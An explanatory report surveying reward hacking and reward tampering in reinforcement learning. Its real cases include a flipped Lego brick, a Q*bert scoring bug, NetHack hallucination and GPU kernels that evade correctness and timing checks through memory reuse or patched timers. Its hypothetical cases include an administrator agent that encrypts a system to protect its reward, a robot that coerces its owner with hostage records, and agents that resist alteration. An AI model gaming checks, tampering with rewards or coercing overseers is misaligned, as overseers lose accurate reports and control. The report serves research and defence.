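The toy-brick task from the start of this report comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). A simulated robot arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When only a finished stack earned a reward, the agents never learned the task, because random movement almost never produces a stack. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In one version, the agent received 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for completing the stack.

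The rule detected a grasp by checking whether the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the paper describes as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is a sensible assumption about a whole brick, but the code measured from the wrong reference point (the bottom face, in DeepMind's later account), so the arm could satisfy the check by flipping the brick. The height of the bottom face was a good sign of lifting while the brick stood upright, so the bug had no effect until the arm tipped the brick.

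The paper lists the flip among the unexpected failures the researchers met while designing the rewards, and shows it in a video. Two other failures on the list did not depend on a faulty calculation. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the agent to grip the brick in a way that was useless for stacking. In the other, the agent held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

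### A fault in the game itself

When researchers use a video game's score as the reward, bugs in the game can make the reward wrong. In Q*bert, a 1980s arcade game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour, and reaches the next round when all of them have changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play Q*bert and seven other Atari games. This method varies whole networks instead of estimating the value of single actions. In each iteration, it made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each of them play, and combined the alterations of the best 50 into the next network.

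In one of the three Q*bert runs, the agent found a bug. After finishing the first round, it hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. For a reason the researchers could not determine, the game did not go on to the second round. The cubes began to blink and the score shot up. After the longer of the two training times, this run averaged 263,242 points, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

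The trick did not always work. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation games, which explains why the standard deviation, 433,050, was larger than the average score. If the low scores were all below 20,000, the other eight games must have averaged more than 900,000.

The size of the false score makes little difference here because the evolution strategy weights the copies by rank. The best copy gets about 8 percent of the total weight whether it wins by one point or by a million. A false reward therefore gives a copy a large weight if it lifts that copy near the top of the ranking. An algorithm that uses the size of each reward would respond much more strongly to a single lucky game.

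### Newer cases

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. The accounts were chosen for being surprising, so they can't show how common such faults are, and several of the experiments are years older than the collection. It also records how people noticed the faults, which research papers often leave out.

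In one account, researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game. The reward rose steadily, and the researchers assumed the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The software then handed the soldiers back to the game's own computer player, which was fairly competent and won. The reward for winning was accurate, but there was a bug in the connection between the training software and the game. The researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary of the area.

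An earlier fault in the same project came from a poor rule rather than a bug. The reward for damaging enemies counted damage to their shields, and some units' shields grow back. The agents let the shields recover and then shot at them again, as often as they could. The program calculated the damage correctly, but the designers should not have rewarded damage to the same shield more than once.

In a Minecraft experiment at OpenAI, an agent was supposed to craft useful items from raw materials, but it got rewards for items it hadn't made. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The game doesn't count this as crafting and the player can't use the item, but the reward code counted it because it was in the inventory. The agent learned to collect these unusable items. Without a working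 crafting table, it could not make a wooden pickaxe, which the researchers believe is the main reason it got no further.

A second agent in the same experiment avoided this problem. It had started from a model trained on the opening minutes of human games, in which players regularly make tables and simple tools. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent succeeds often enough at later tasks with larger rewards, pursuing the phantom items loses it more reward than it gains. The same reasoning fits the brick example, where flipping the brick earned 0.25 and finishing the stack earned 1. An agent can keep collecting a false reward for a long time simply because it has not yet found the larger, intended one.

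The other case comes from NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels, and the reward code checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with an additional reward based on a language model's assessment of what counts as progress in the game. It succeeded 40 percent of the time at a task where earlier methods had often failed. When the researchers examined its games, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted, killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations in the game. Every monster on the screen then changed its appearance at each step, and often one next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, which the code counted as success.

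None of the earlier algorithms tested on this task had found the trick. The researchers speculate that the additional reward made their agent explore better and so reach rarer parts of the game. If they are right, weaker agents' failure to find bugs is poor evidence that an environment has none, and developers need to repeat their checks whenever they train a more capable agent.

Reward code can also fail on inputs its programmers didn't expect. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs that search for mathematical objects, and a second program runs and scores them. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary decimal numbers. Others returned lists of identical entries, which triggered special cases in the scoring code. He thinks that running a model's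 code to score it invites more of these problems than scoring a more restricted kind of answer, because the code can affect so much of the system that runs it.

### Flawed test suites

Many coding tasks now use a test suite to decide whether a model's program is correct. A suite that wrongly passes or fails a program makes the same kind of error as the faulty checks in Minecraft and NetHack. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, runs tests on a model's code changes for 500 real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions.

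That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably much lower, because models usually pass those, and they would rarely pass tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

The audit shows that some scores on SWE-bench Verified were too low. It doesn't show that any model learned from the faulty tests, because SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark and not a training reward. If such tests were used in training with GRPO, a model would learn nothing from a group of answers that were all rejected, because their rewards would be equal. But if a test demanded a function name that the task never mentions, and one answer happened to use it, training would reinforce everything else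 in that answer too.

Tests can also be too lenient. Dharna and colleagues note that language models can write code that passes its tests but still contains security holes.

### Planting bugs to test the debugging tools

When an agent misbehaves, programmers can look for the cause with tools meant to explain what a reinforcement learning agent is doing, for example by marking the parts of a picture that influenced an action or by splitting the reward into its components. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes to compare these tools by planting known faults and measuring how well a language-model programmer repairs the agent with each tool's help. The benchmark, EvalXRL, has a design and hypotheses but no results yet.

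The score for a repair would be

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where each P is the agent's performance at its task. If the broken agent earns 20 points, a healthy one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair scores 0.75. A programmer with no explanation tool would face the same faults, and a tool would get credit only for the improvement over that programmer. Another programmer would receive a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in finding it and how much in fixing it.

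The planned faults show that many different causes can produce similar behaviour. Several involve a small grid world where a large treasure gives a reward of 10 and a small one gives a reward of 1. Others involve a simulated cooling system for a data centre.

| Planned fault | Is the reward false? | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of every reward | Yes: large and small treasures pay the same | Takes whichever treasure is nearest |
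| Pay 1.5 for a large treasure | Yes: it pays too little | Stays near the small treasures |
| Set the discount factor γ to 0.3 instead of 0.99 | No | Settles for small treasures nearby |
| Make a temperature sensor read 5°C too high | Only if the reward uses the same reading | Cools too much |
| Train on summer weather, then run in winter | No | Cools badly in unfamiliar conditions |

With γ = 0.3, a large treasure reached on the agent's third step is worth 10 × 0.3², or 0.9, which is less than a small treasure on the next step. With γ = 0.99, it would be worth 9.8. The agent with the wrong discount factor therefore behaves much like the one with the wrong treasure value, although its rewards are all correct, and a programmer who saw only the behaviour could easily spend days looking for the bug in the wrong file.

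Rachum and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to identify what was wrong with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Showing them altered game situations that would have changed the agent's action raised the share who found the flaw from 57 to 90 percent. But in earlier tests of tools for auditing language models, tools that did well on their own often failed to help an AI investigator. Rachum and colleagues expect that for at least one combination of tool and fault, the explanation will make the repair worse because the tool reports a real symptom that is not the cause.

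### What testing can catch

The easiest check is a unit test, a short program that gives the reward code a situation with a known answer and compares the result. To catch the reversed sign, a programmer could give the complete formula two texts with the same KL divergence and check that the happier one gets a higher reward. A test of the penalty alone would have passed, because the two reversals in the faulty version cancelled and text further from natural language still got a lower reward.

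To find a dormant bug, a programmer has to trigger it without knowing what triggers it. One way is to write down the assumption behind a rule and have a program search for cases that violate it. The brick rule relied on the assumption that only the arm could bring the brick above 3 centimetres. A test could place the brick on the table in thousands of random orientations, with the arm well away from it, and report any that earned the grasping reward. It would probably have found the flip within seconds. A test for Minecraft could look for items that earn a reward without a matching crafting event. No unit test of the researchers' code would have caught the Q*bert bug, because that code correctly copied a score that the game had got wrong.

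A separate measure of success, which the agent is not trained on, can catch such bugs. In Q*bert, logging completed rounds alongside the score would have shown that the agent scored nearly a million points without reaching the second round. In NetHack, a log of dungeon levels would have shown the agent meeting the Oracle on level one, where the Oracle never is. The measure has to be independent of the bug, so logging successful grasps would not help if the log used the same wrong point on the brick.

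Two other cases in the collection by Dharna and colleagues show how an independent measurement can expose a false reward. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit that produces a steady oscillation, and one circuit got a nearly perfect score. An oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed that the circuit's frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was picking up radio waves from nearby computers, which happened to be stable enough over the 2 milliseconds that the scoring program sampled. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game, and the agent found movements that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. This trick fails in the real game, so the natural check is to test the agent there.

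Inspecting the highest-scoring runs is useful when a bug gives far higher scores than normal play. Someone who watched three of the 30 Q*bert games at random would have had a 38 percent chance of missing all eight that used the bug, but the highest-scoring game would have shown it. Sorting by score helps even more early in training, when perhaps one game in a thousand triggers the bug, because it brings that game to the top before the behaviour becomes routine.

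Sorting by reward helps less when a false reward is no larger than a genuine one. Flipping a brick earns the same 0.25 as really grasping it, and a hallucinated Oracle counts as one success like any other. In the StarCraft battles, even a separate count of victories would not have revealed the fault, because the teams did win. The researchers found it only by watching how the teams won.

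## Can an overflow or memory error hand an agent a false reward?

A reward rule that looks correct can still produce a false reward if the computer stores or reads a number wrongly. Three such faults are easy to confuse. A number overflow occurs when a value grows too large for its place in memory and turns into a different value. A buffer overflow occurs when data spill into neighbouring memory, as in the hypothetical example of the robot in the shower. Stale-memory reuse occurs when a program reads an old result as if it were new. Automated searches have earned false scores from number overflows and from old results.

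### A number that wraps round

Computers often store a whole number in a fixed number of bits. A signed 16-bit number can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Adding 1 to 32,767 produces the bit pattern for −32,768, so a counter that passes the top of its range wraps round to the bottom, and one that passes the bottom wraps round to the top. If a robot starts at zero and loses a point for every collision, its 32,769th collision raises its total from −32,768 to 32,767.

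*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm in 1997 to design control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. A simulator calculated the forces, and each version of the software scored well if it put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. The score acted as a reward because the algorithm bred new versions from the high scorers.

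Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so the simulator was the likely cause. Some controllers created a force too large for the simulator to store, and the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress, so a controller that braked extremely hard could get a perfect score.

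The anecdote's heading calls this a floating-point overflow, but rolling over to zero is typical of whole numbers. Floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions and very large values, normally become a special value for infinity when they overflow. Either the simulator stored the force as a whole number at some stage, or the retelling simplifies what happened.

The reward can stay correct even when the score counter wraps around. The counter in Q*bert only goes up to 99,999, and the blinking-cube bug made it roll over many times. If the training software had rewarded each change in the counter, a step from 99,990 to 15 would have given the agent a reward of -99,975, and no game could have earned more than 99,999 in total. Since the reported scores reached nearly a million, the software must have allowed for the wrap.

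### A message that overwrites the reward

Suppose the cleaning robot has a bumper that measures the pressure at every point of contact, on a scale from 0 to 255. The program copies these readings into eight cells of memory, and the ninth cell holds the reward. Nobody expected the robot to touch more than eight points at once.

| Moment | Cells 1 to 8 | Cell 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward code has just run | Old bumper readings | 1 |
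| A message with eight readings arrives | New readings | 1 |
| A message with nine readings arrives | The first eight readings | 200, the ninth reading |

The robot wedges itself under a radiator and touches nine points. The copying code doesn't check the length of the message, so it writes the ninth pressure, 200, over the reward. The learning algorithm reads 200 as the reward and makes wedging more likely. Pushing harder might then raise the reward to 230. But if the reward code runs after the message arrives, it writes the correct reward back into cell 9 and the fault does no harm.

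Some bugs let a player run code by getting their input into the place where the processor reads its next instructions. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* mentions a bug of this kind in some Super Mario environments, where the right sequence of in-game actions can execute arbitrary code. In principle, that code could redefine the score. The post does not name anyone who has demonstrated the bug or report any agent that has used it.

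In January 2026 an AI agent wrote a program with a buffer overflow and got a false score, although the overflow did not overwrite the score. Wafer, the company that ran the agent, describes the incident in its *Case Study* (2026). The agent was working on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. In each task, the agent must write a faster version of a standard calculation as a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU).

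The agent's kernel needed 65,792 bytes of a fast type of memory on a chip that allows 65,536. Its main array used the full allowance, and two 128-byte arrays exceeded it. The chip's system software ran the kernel anyway. The kernel read and wrote memory outside its allowance, returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds, and passed the check with a supposed speedup of 104.89 times.

The overflow made the answer wrong, but the checker's tolerance was too loose to catch it. Each correct answer was a list of 16,384 probabilities that add up to 1, so a typical value was about 0.00006. The checker accepted any number within 0.001 of the right one, which is about 16 times the typical value. A list of zeros would probably have passed too. Wafer's staff became suspicious only because the speed looked impossible.

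This was an evaluation run, so no model learned from the false score. The code looks more like a miscount of 256 bytes than an attempt to cheat, but in training the reward would still have reinforced it.

### An old result that passes as new

Sakana AI's system for writing GPU kernels also benefited from a memory fault. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models propose several kernels at a time, and a program checks each kernel's result against a reference program's and measures its speed. The next prompt includes up to five kernels that passed, ordered from slowest to fastest. If a kernel looked fast only because of a fault in the checker, it would appear last, as the best example to follow. The paper reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the system succeeded, and speedups of at least 50 times for a few operations.

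Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. A Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they had avoided the correctness check, according to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025). In a February 2025 statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI conceded that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code.

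The quoted statement does not explain how the exploit worked. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a language model to write kernels, describes a bug in KernelBench that is consistent with the statement, though this does not prove that Sakana's system used the same bug. The benchmark ran the reference program and then immediately ran the tested kernel, whose output reused the memory that still held the reference program's output. If the task is to calculate 1,000 numbers and a kernel calculates only the first 100, the other 900 are already in memory from the reference program. The whole answer is therefore correct, and the kernel may finish in a tenth of the time.

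*Kevin* solved this by running the tested kernel first, before the reference program could leave a correct answer in memory for it to reuse. Another precaution is to fill the output memory with an impossible value before each run, so that any number the kernel fails to calculate is easy to detect.

A kernel can also reuse an old result by design. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, some kernels saved the correct answer during the correctness check and returned it again during the speed test. The researchers detected this in 67 submissions (1.6 percent) and rejected 589 (14.5 percent) for exploits of all kinds. These figures include only what their checks caught. The computer's memory worked properly in the 67 cases, but the speed test treated a stored answer as evidence of a fast calculation.

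Changing the input before every timed run would expose a kernel that repeats its last answer. *CANN Bench* (2026) offers this as an optional safeguard, and gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel inside a complete AI framework, where stale results quickly corrupt the model's calculations, which then fail an accuracy test.

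### The system administrator that finds its own reward

An agent with enough access to a computer can change its reward without any overflow. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a hypothetical program that works as a system administrator. It monitors memory, storage and the network, blocks attacks and installs security patches. Its carefully designed reward function covers both the performance and the integrity of the system, and the program keeps learning after its owners deploy it.

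One day, while inspecting a suspicious process, the program notices a variable in memory that is almost perfectly correlated with its reward. It discovers that changing this variable raises its reward many orders of magnitude above the normal range. It then starts to encrypt the system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

The program could not identify the variable that controls its reward from the correlation alone. A log might contain a copy of every reward, which would match just as well, but changing the copy would not affect the reward. To tell the two apart, the program has to change the variable and see what happens, or understand the code that uses it. Its normal duties bring it close to doing this, because it needs access to memory to investigate attacks.

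The encryption is harder to explain as simple trial and error, because the program would have to encrypt the system before it could learn that this protects its reward. An agent that models its surroundings and plans ahead could predict that its owners might reset the variable. Everitt and Hutter say that most of their examples have not happened, and that they chose them as plausible problems for advanced future systems.

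### What an agent needs to exploit a memory fault

An agent can exploit a memory error only if its actions can trigger the error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes another case, from a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board, in which students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose extremely distant squares because its outputs grew exponentially. When it chose one, the opposing program enlarged its stored board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Opening with such a move won many games, so the evolutionary algorithm selected for it. The trick would have been impossible if the network could only choose squares near existing pieces.

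Agents that write code can trigger far more memory faults than agents that press buttons in a game. Every GPU kernel, for example, reserves, reads and writes memory, so a single ordinary programming mistake in one can cause a fault.

The agent also has to find the fault. This was easy for Feldt's algorithm because many different controllers could produce an excessive force. But if a bug requires 20 exact button presses, with eight buttons to choose from, a random player has about one chance in a billion billion of triggering it on any attempt, and 19 correct presses bring no reward to learn from. An agent that can read the game's code, or has read a description of the bug, might work out the sequence without trial and error.

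One false reward is usually not enough to establish a behaviour, so the fault has to produce the reward repeatedly, though the underlying error can vary. Wafer's kernel produced different garbage on different runs and still passed. Feldt's simulator recorded a force of zero only some of the time, but often enough for the search to favour those controllers.

### Which defences work

Memory-safe languages prevent most buffer overflows. Java, Python and ordinary Rust code check every access to an array and raise an error instead of writing past its end. In the bumper example, the ninth reading would cause an error and leave the reward untouched. But Python programs for machine learning pass most heavy calculations to C++ libraries and GPU kernels, which lack this protection. Memory safety also doesn't prevent the other two faults. Java's standard integers wrap around without warning, and a program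 can read last week's result from the correct variable without violating memory safety.

An error that stops the program can also create a false reward if nobody has decided how to score a crash. Suppose a robot loses one point per second until it finishes a job that takes a minute. If a crash ends the attempt after one second with no further penalty, the robot loses 1 point by crashing and 60 by doing the job. *Kevin* describes running each kernel in a sandbox, an isolated environment, so that an illegal memory access could not crash the training process. Even with a sandbox, the failed attempt still needs a low reward.

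A range check rejects impossible values. If the cleaning robot can remove at most 12 messes at once, a check just before the learner reads the reward would catch the 200 from its bumper but miss a false 9. In Feldt's simulator the wrong value was zero, which a check on the final force would have accepted, so the check has to come earlier, at the calculation that overflows. Saturating arithmetic, which stops at the largest value instead of wrapping round, is another option. With it, the most violent controllers would have recorded the largest force and received poor scores.

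Comparing two measurements can reveal a wrong value even if it is within the valid range. Stopping a 20-tonne aircraft from 70 metres per second in three seconds takes an average force of about 470,000 newtons. If the simulator reports that the aircraft stopped but that the force was zero, at least one of those values is wrong.

A newer version of the system software on Wafer's chip blocks any kernel that requests more memory than the limit. Wafer also added a test that runs each kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. This catches garbage output that changes between runs, but neither this test nor the original tolerance of 0.001 would catch a kernel that always returned zeros.

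Running the scorer as a separate process can protect the reward from a memory fault in the agent's program, because the operating system normally prevents other programs from writing to the scorer's memory. In *SOL-ExecBench*, 134 kernels (3.3 percent of submissions) replaced important timing functions with versions that reported artificially short times. The design of *RealisticTritonBench* prevents a kernel from raising its score by modifying the evaluation tools.

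A separate scorer does not correct false inputs. It would still have given Feldt's controllers perfect scores, because the simulator would have sent it a force of zero. Separation also fails if the agent has administrator rights on the scorer's computer, as the program in Everitt and Hutter's scenario might. In their post on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

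### Why a cap on the reward leaves the incentive

Designers can limit the damage from a very large false reward by capping every reward, for instance at 1. Suppose honest work gives an average reward of 0.6 per step and a fault gives a reward of 32,767. If the learning algorithm moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, triggering the fault once by accident raises the estimated value of doing so from 0 to about 3,277. With a cap of 1, the first accident raises it to only 0.1, and it takes nine accidents to pass 0.6. The cap gives people more time to notice the fault, and an accident that never recurs does little harm.

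A cap also reduces how much reward an agent will give up to reach the fault. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 0.6 on every step forever is worth 60. Earning the capped reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 100, but less if the agent must first take a detour without reward. That detour is worthwhile if it takes at most 50 steps with the cap, or 1,085 without it.

In both cases, an agent that is already close to the fault earns more reward by using it. In the system-administrator scenario, the reward rises far above its normal range, but the formal model in the same paper limits every reward to between 0 and 1. Everitt and Hutter show that even with this limit, any history in which every reward is 1 is optimal for an agent that maximises its reward signal, no matter how the agent obtained those rewards. The fault gives the agent an advantage unless honest work already earns the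 maximum reward at every step.

The code also has to apply the cap after the error occurs. If the reward code caps its result at 1 and a buffer overflow then writes 200 to the same memory location, the learner receives 200.

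## In what ways can an agent influence its own reward?

A memory fault can let an agent overwrite its stored reward, but an agent can also influence its reward in many ways that don't require a fault. For example, a cleaning robot can reach its camera with the arm that holds the mop, and it may be able to talk to the person who scores its work.

Everitt and Hutter proposed a systematic way to look for such openings. The designer draws a diagram of everything between the agent's actions and its reward, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another. For each part, the designer then asks whether it could be wrong from the start and whether the agent's actions could change it. A part can have one problem without the other. The score in the boat race was a poor measure of racing from the start, but the boat never altered it. A reward function could also start out perfect but be stored on a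 computer where the agent can edit it.

### The reward number and the reward function

Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button on its head, and the robot discovers that banging its head against a wall also presses the button. The robot can now get reward regardless of what the person thinks of its behavior, which is a simple case of wireheading. A reward can also be wrong without interference, but then the error usually comes from the function that calculated it.

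Everitt and Hutter give a real example of a reward function that was wrong from the start. Saunders and colleagues had an agent play Road Runner, a video game in which a pursuer chases the player down a road. The agent learned to get itself killed at the end of the first level and so avoided the harder second level.

In one hypothetical example of an agent changing its reward function, a manufacturer sends its machines software updates by radio, and one machine works out how to write itself an update with a reward function that always returns the maximum. A new function can affect every reward that follows, while changing a single reward affects only one step. A program that rewrites its own code to improve itself could also introduce a subtle error into its reward function by accident.

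### The observations

A reward function depends on the data its sensors provide, so an agent can gain reward when that data is wrong. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car rewarded for reaching its destination finds a bug in its GPS receiver that can make it appear to be there already, and it stops driving. The car exploits an existing fault, but an agent can also disable working sensors. A surveillance system that earns reward when it sees less crime might short-circuit its own cameras so that they go black and no crime appears.

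A vacuum cleaner that earns reward for seeing no dirt might point its camera at the clean part of the room. This case is harder to classify because the camera works and the picture is accurate. Everitt and colleagues suggest a test in their paper on tampering. Designers assume some relationship between the sensor readings and the facts that matter for the task, and they expect it to vary a little, since a robot has to turn its head to work. The agent tampers with its input if it changes this relationship beyond the intended range. By this test, taping a photograph of a clean floor to the lens is tampering, even though the camera still accurately records what is in front of it.

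An agent can also distort its observations to its own disadvantage. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a program that tests websites for security holes and has a rate limiter, which restricts how fast it sends requests. Under pressure, the limiter answers requests itself with a 503 code, the standard reply of a server that is temporarily unavailable. The reward calculation can't distinguish this reply from a real failure of the website. A learner that loses reward for failures would therefore learn to avoid pages where its own limiter had answered.

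This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The preprint's only author describes his own system and doesn't report how often the limiter misled a learner. The exported data from the main experiments contain no such events, but this means little because the software used in those experiments did not pass on the flag that would have marked them. Moutesidis gives figures for a coding fault in the same project, in which some tools recorded an empty web address and so appeared to be doing something new each time they ran. Two versions of the program each kept rerunning a tool that always failed. One scored +44.4 because its tool recorded no address, and the other scored −8.1.

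### The people who judge

Human judges can also misjudge what they see. The example of the gripper that hovered between the camera and the object comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind. People chose between two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a reward model learned from their choices, as in OpenAI's later work on language models. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

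In the grasping task, the judges saw a flat picture, and a gripper in front of an object looked much like a gripper around it. The reward model learned this mistake from any judge who made it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This fix depended on somebody noticing the trick, and it would not help against an illusion unrelated to depth.

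The gripper affected what the judges saw, but an agent could also pressure the judges themselves. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control. The remote only responds to the owner's fingerprint and sends the rewards over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. The technical safeguards all work, but the owner still presses the button to save the records, knowing what the robot is doing.

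When a reward function is trained on human feedback, a distorted answer can affect many later rewards. In another scenario, an AI system runs a city's services and learns what residents want from an online form. It discovers that it can fill in the form too, and soon approves everything it does, including its own use of the form. An agent can also influence feedback less obviously, by asking leading questions. A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils could word a question so that its supervisor will almost certainly answer "paper clips". The supervisor really did give that answer, but it is weak evidence of what they want, and a reward model that treats it as reliable will be trained incorrectly.

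These scenarios are hypothetical. Everitt and colleagues mention one possible case in current technology. Stuart Russell has hypothesized that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to generate more likes. If he is right, and the algorithms' task is to provide useful content, they are already tampering with their reward. The paper includes no measurements that test his hypothesis.

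### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what ideal agents would do if they could control everything they observe. In its thought experiment, a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world. With every action, the agent also writes a small program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before passing the result to the agent. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. A cleaning robot's delusion box could be a screen in front of its camera that shows whatever picture the robot chooses.

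Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | What the box would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, which arrives as part of each observation | Yes | The maximum reward, with the rest of the observation unchanged |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal as soon as possible, judged by its observations | Yes | The shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
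| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | Something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently | Little that it could learn from |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to weigh the benefit of the box against the possibility that there is no box. Let p be the probability that the box exists, in the agent's estimation, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least p per step, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most

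pr + (1−p)

because even in a world without a box the reward cannot exceed 1. Using the box is therefore the better choice once p is above

1/(2−r)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.6, the agent switches to the box by the time it is 71 percent sure that the box exists. If honest work brings 0.9, it may need to be 91 percent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

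The goal-seeking agent may need much less certainty that the box exists, because it values speed. Each extra step halves the value of reaching its goal. If the real job takes five steps and the box can make the job look finished after one, the agent uses the box once it thinks the box is more than 6.25 percent likely to exist.

A knowledge-seeking agent gains most from observations it cannot predict. Because it wrote the program in the box, it soon has nothing left to learn from the output, but it can still learn from the world outside. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability, since the agent could never learn to predict such output. The result is also of limited use for building agents that do other tasks, such as cleaning a floor, because this agent's only aim is to learn.

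When they use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening around them. The reinforcement-learning agent still can, because it replaces only its reward.

This matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can alter the agent's code. Ring and Orseau analyse a simple case in which the only possible alteration turns the agent into a passive program that receives no reward. The reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent that only tries to preserve its code. Because the box supplies the maximum reward, the agent can lose reward only if something alters it. An agent that has taken control of its reward may therefore remain very active. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats to reach safety. They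 present most of this reasoning as arguments, not rigorous proofs.

Amodei and colleagues suggested using delusion boxes as a practical test. Researchers can attach one to any training environment and look for learning methods that lead an agent to still pursue the task outside the box. The group thought that building environments in which delusion boxes arise naturally would be even more valuable, because an agent would meet them in many different forms.

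### Learning a reward function while maximising it

The agents in Ring and Orseau's paper have fixed objectives, but many systems learn their reward function from people. If an agent acts on the function while still learning it, its actions can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this goes wrong.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it learns on average. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but cannot change.

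In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts a reward function that gives 10. If it is "doctor", the child adopts one that gives only 1, because success as a doctor is harder to achieve. Suppose the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximises reward then asks the mother. The process is riggable because the child can determine which reward function it adopts by choosing which parent to ask.

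Suppose instead that the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favour. The process is then uninfluenceable, because the child can find out the parents' answer but can't change it.

Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might adopt. In the example of the parents who disagree, suppose there is also a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. If banking is the right career, asking the mother gives a reward of 9 and asking the father gives 10. If medicine is the right career, asking the mother gives 0 and asking the father gives 1. Asking the father is better in both cases, but the child still asks the mother, because her answer makes banking the goal and gives a reward of 9, while the father's answer makes medicine the goal and gives a reward of 1.

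Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world based on this story, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. In one version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent could have gone straight to the money for a reward of 9.9. Instead, it first walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only her actual answer would set its goal. It ended up with a reward of 9.5.

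In another version, both parents would say "doctor". As long as the agent asked neither parent, its reward was the average of the two reward functions. It learned to go for the money without asking. It calculated that this trip was worth 4.9, but the trip was worth −0.1 under the "doctor" reward function, which was the correct one.

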